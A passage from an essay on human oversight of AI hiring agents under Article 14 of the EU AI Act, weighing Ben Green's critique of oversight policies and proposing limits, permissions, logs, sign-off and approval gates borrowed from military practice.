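Suppliers could still help by stating in the contract which tasks they have tested, in what conditions, and how often the model failed. An official who used the model outside those tasks or conditions would then be personally responsible for taking a documented risk.

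### Green's objection to human oversight

People may be unable to provide the oversight a rule requires, wherever the rule comes from. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions assigned to them. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate and let the agencies and companies behind those systems shift the blame to the overseer.

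The recruiter could easily end up in this position. Suppose the software ranks older applicants too low, and he has a minute to review each file. His employer can tell a rejected applicant that a human made the decision, and can tell a court that the human failed to follow instructions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that how far an overseer followed instructions will matter if the system causes harm.

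A defender of Article 14 could reply that the EU requires oversight in addition to a sound system. The Act has rules on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite them. Removing the recruiter would not make the ranking fairer, and it would leave one fewer person to notice the problem.

This reply answers the claim that oversight is useless, but it answers Green's own proposal less well. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and to submit both to public review. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but doesn't prescribe an experiment to establish it. The employer could run one with little effort by planting unfair rankings among old applications and counting how many the recruiter catches. If he misses most of them, the employer should change the system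 or give him more time, and should not cite his approval as a safeguard.

### What an employer could borrow

Testing people as well as software is probably the military practice that transfers best. The limits in a mission order transfer too. The employer could let the agent rank up to 200 applications for one post by Friday and give it no access to the email system. Software permissions can enforce these limits whether or not the recruiter is paying attention.

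One manager should be responsible for the agent, sign off on its limits and have the authority to switch it off. If the employer wants to use the agent for another post, she should have to sign off again. Logs are easier to keep for the agent than for a munition, because the computer is still intact after a mistake. The logs should record what the recruiter saw and how long he looked at it.

Employers lack military discipline, but technical controls can replace some of it. If the email system blocks every rejection until a named person approves it, the recruiter can't skip that step, and the employer doesn't need the threat of punishment to enforce it. The lack of a defined mission is harder to fix. An employer who cannot describe a task precisely enough to set limits on it should have the agent propose each action and wait for approval.
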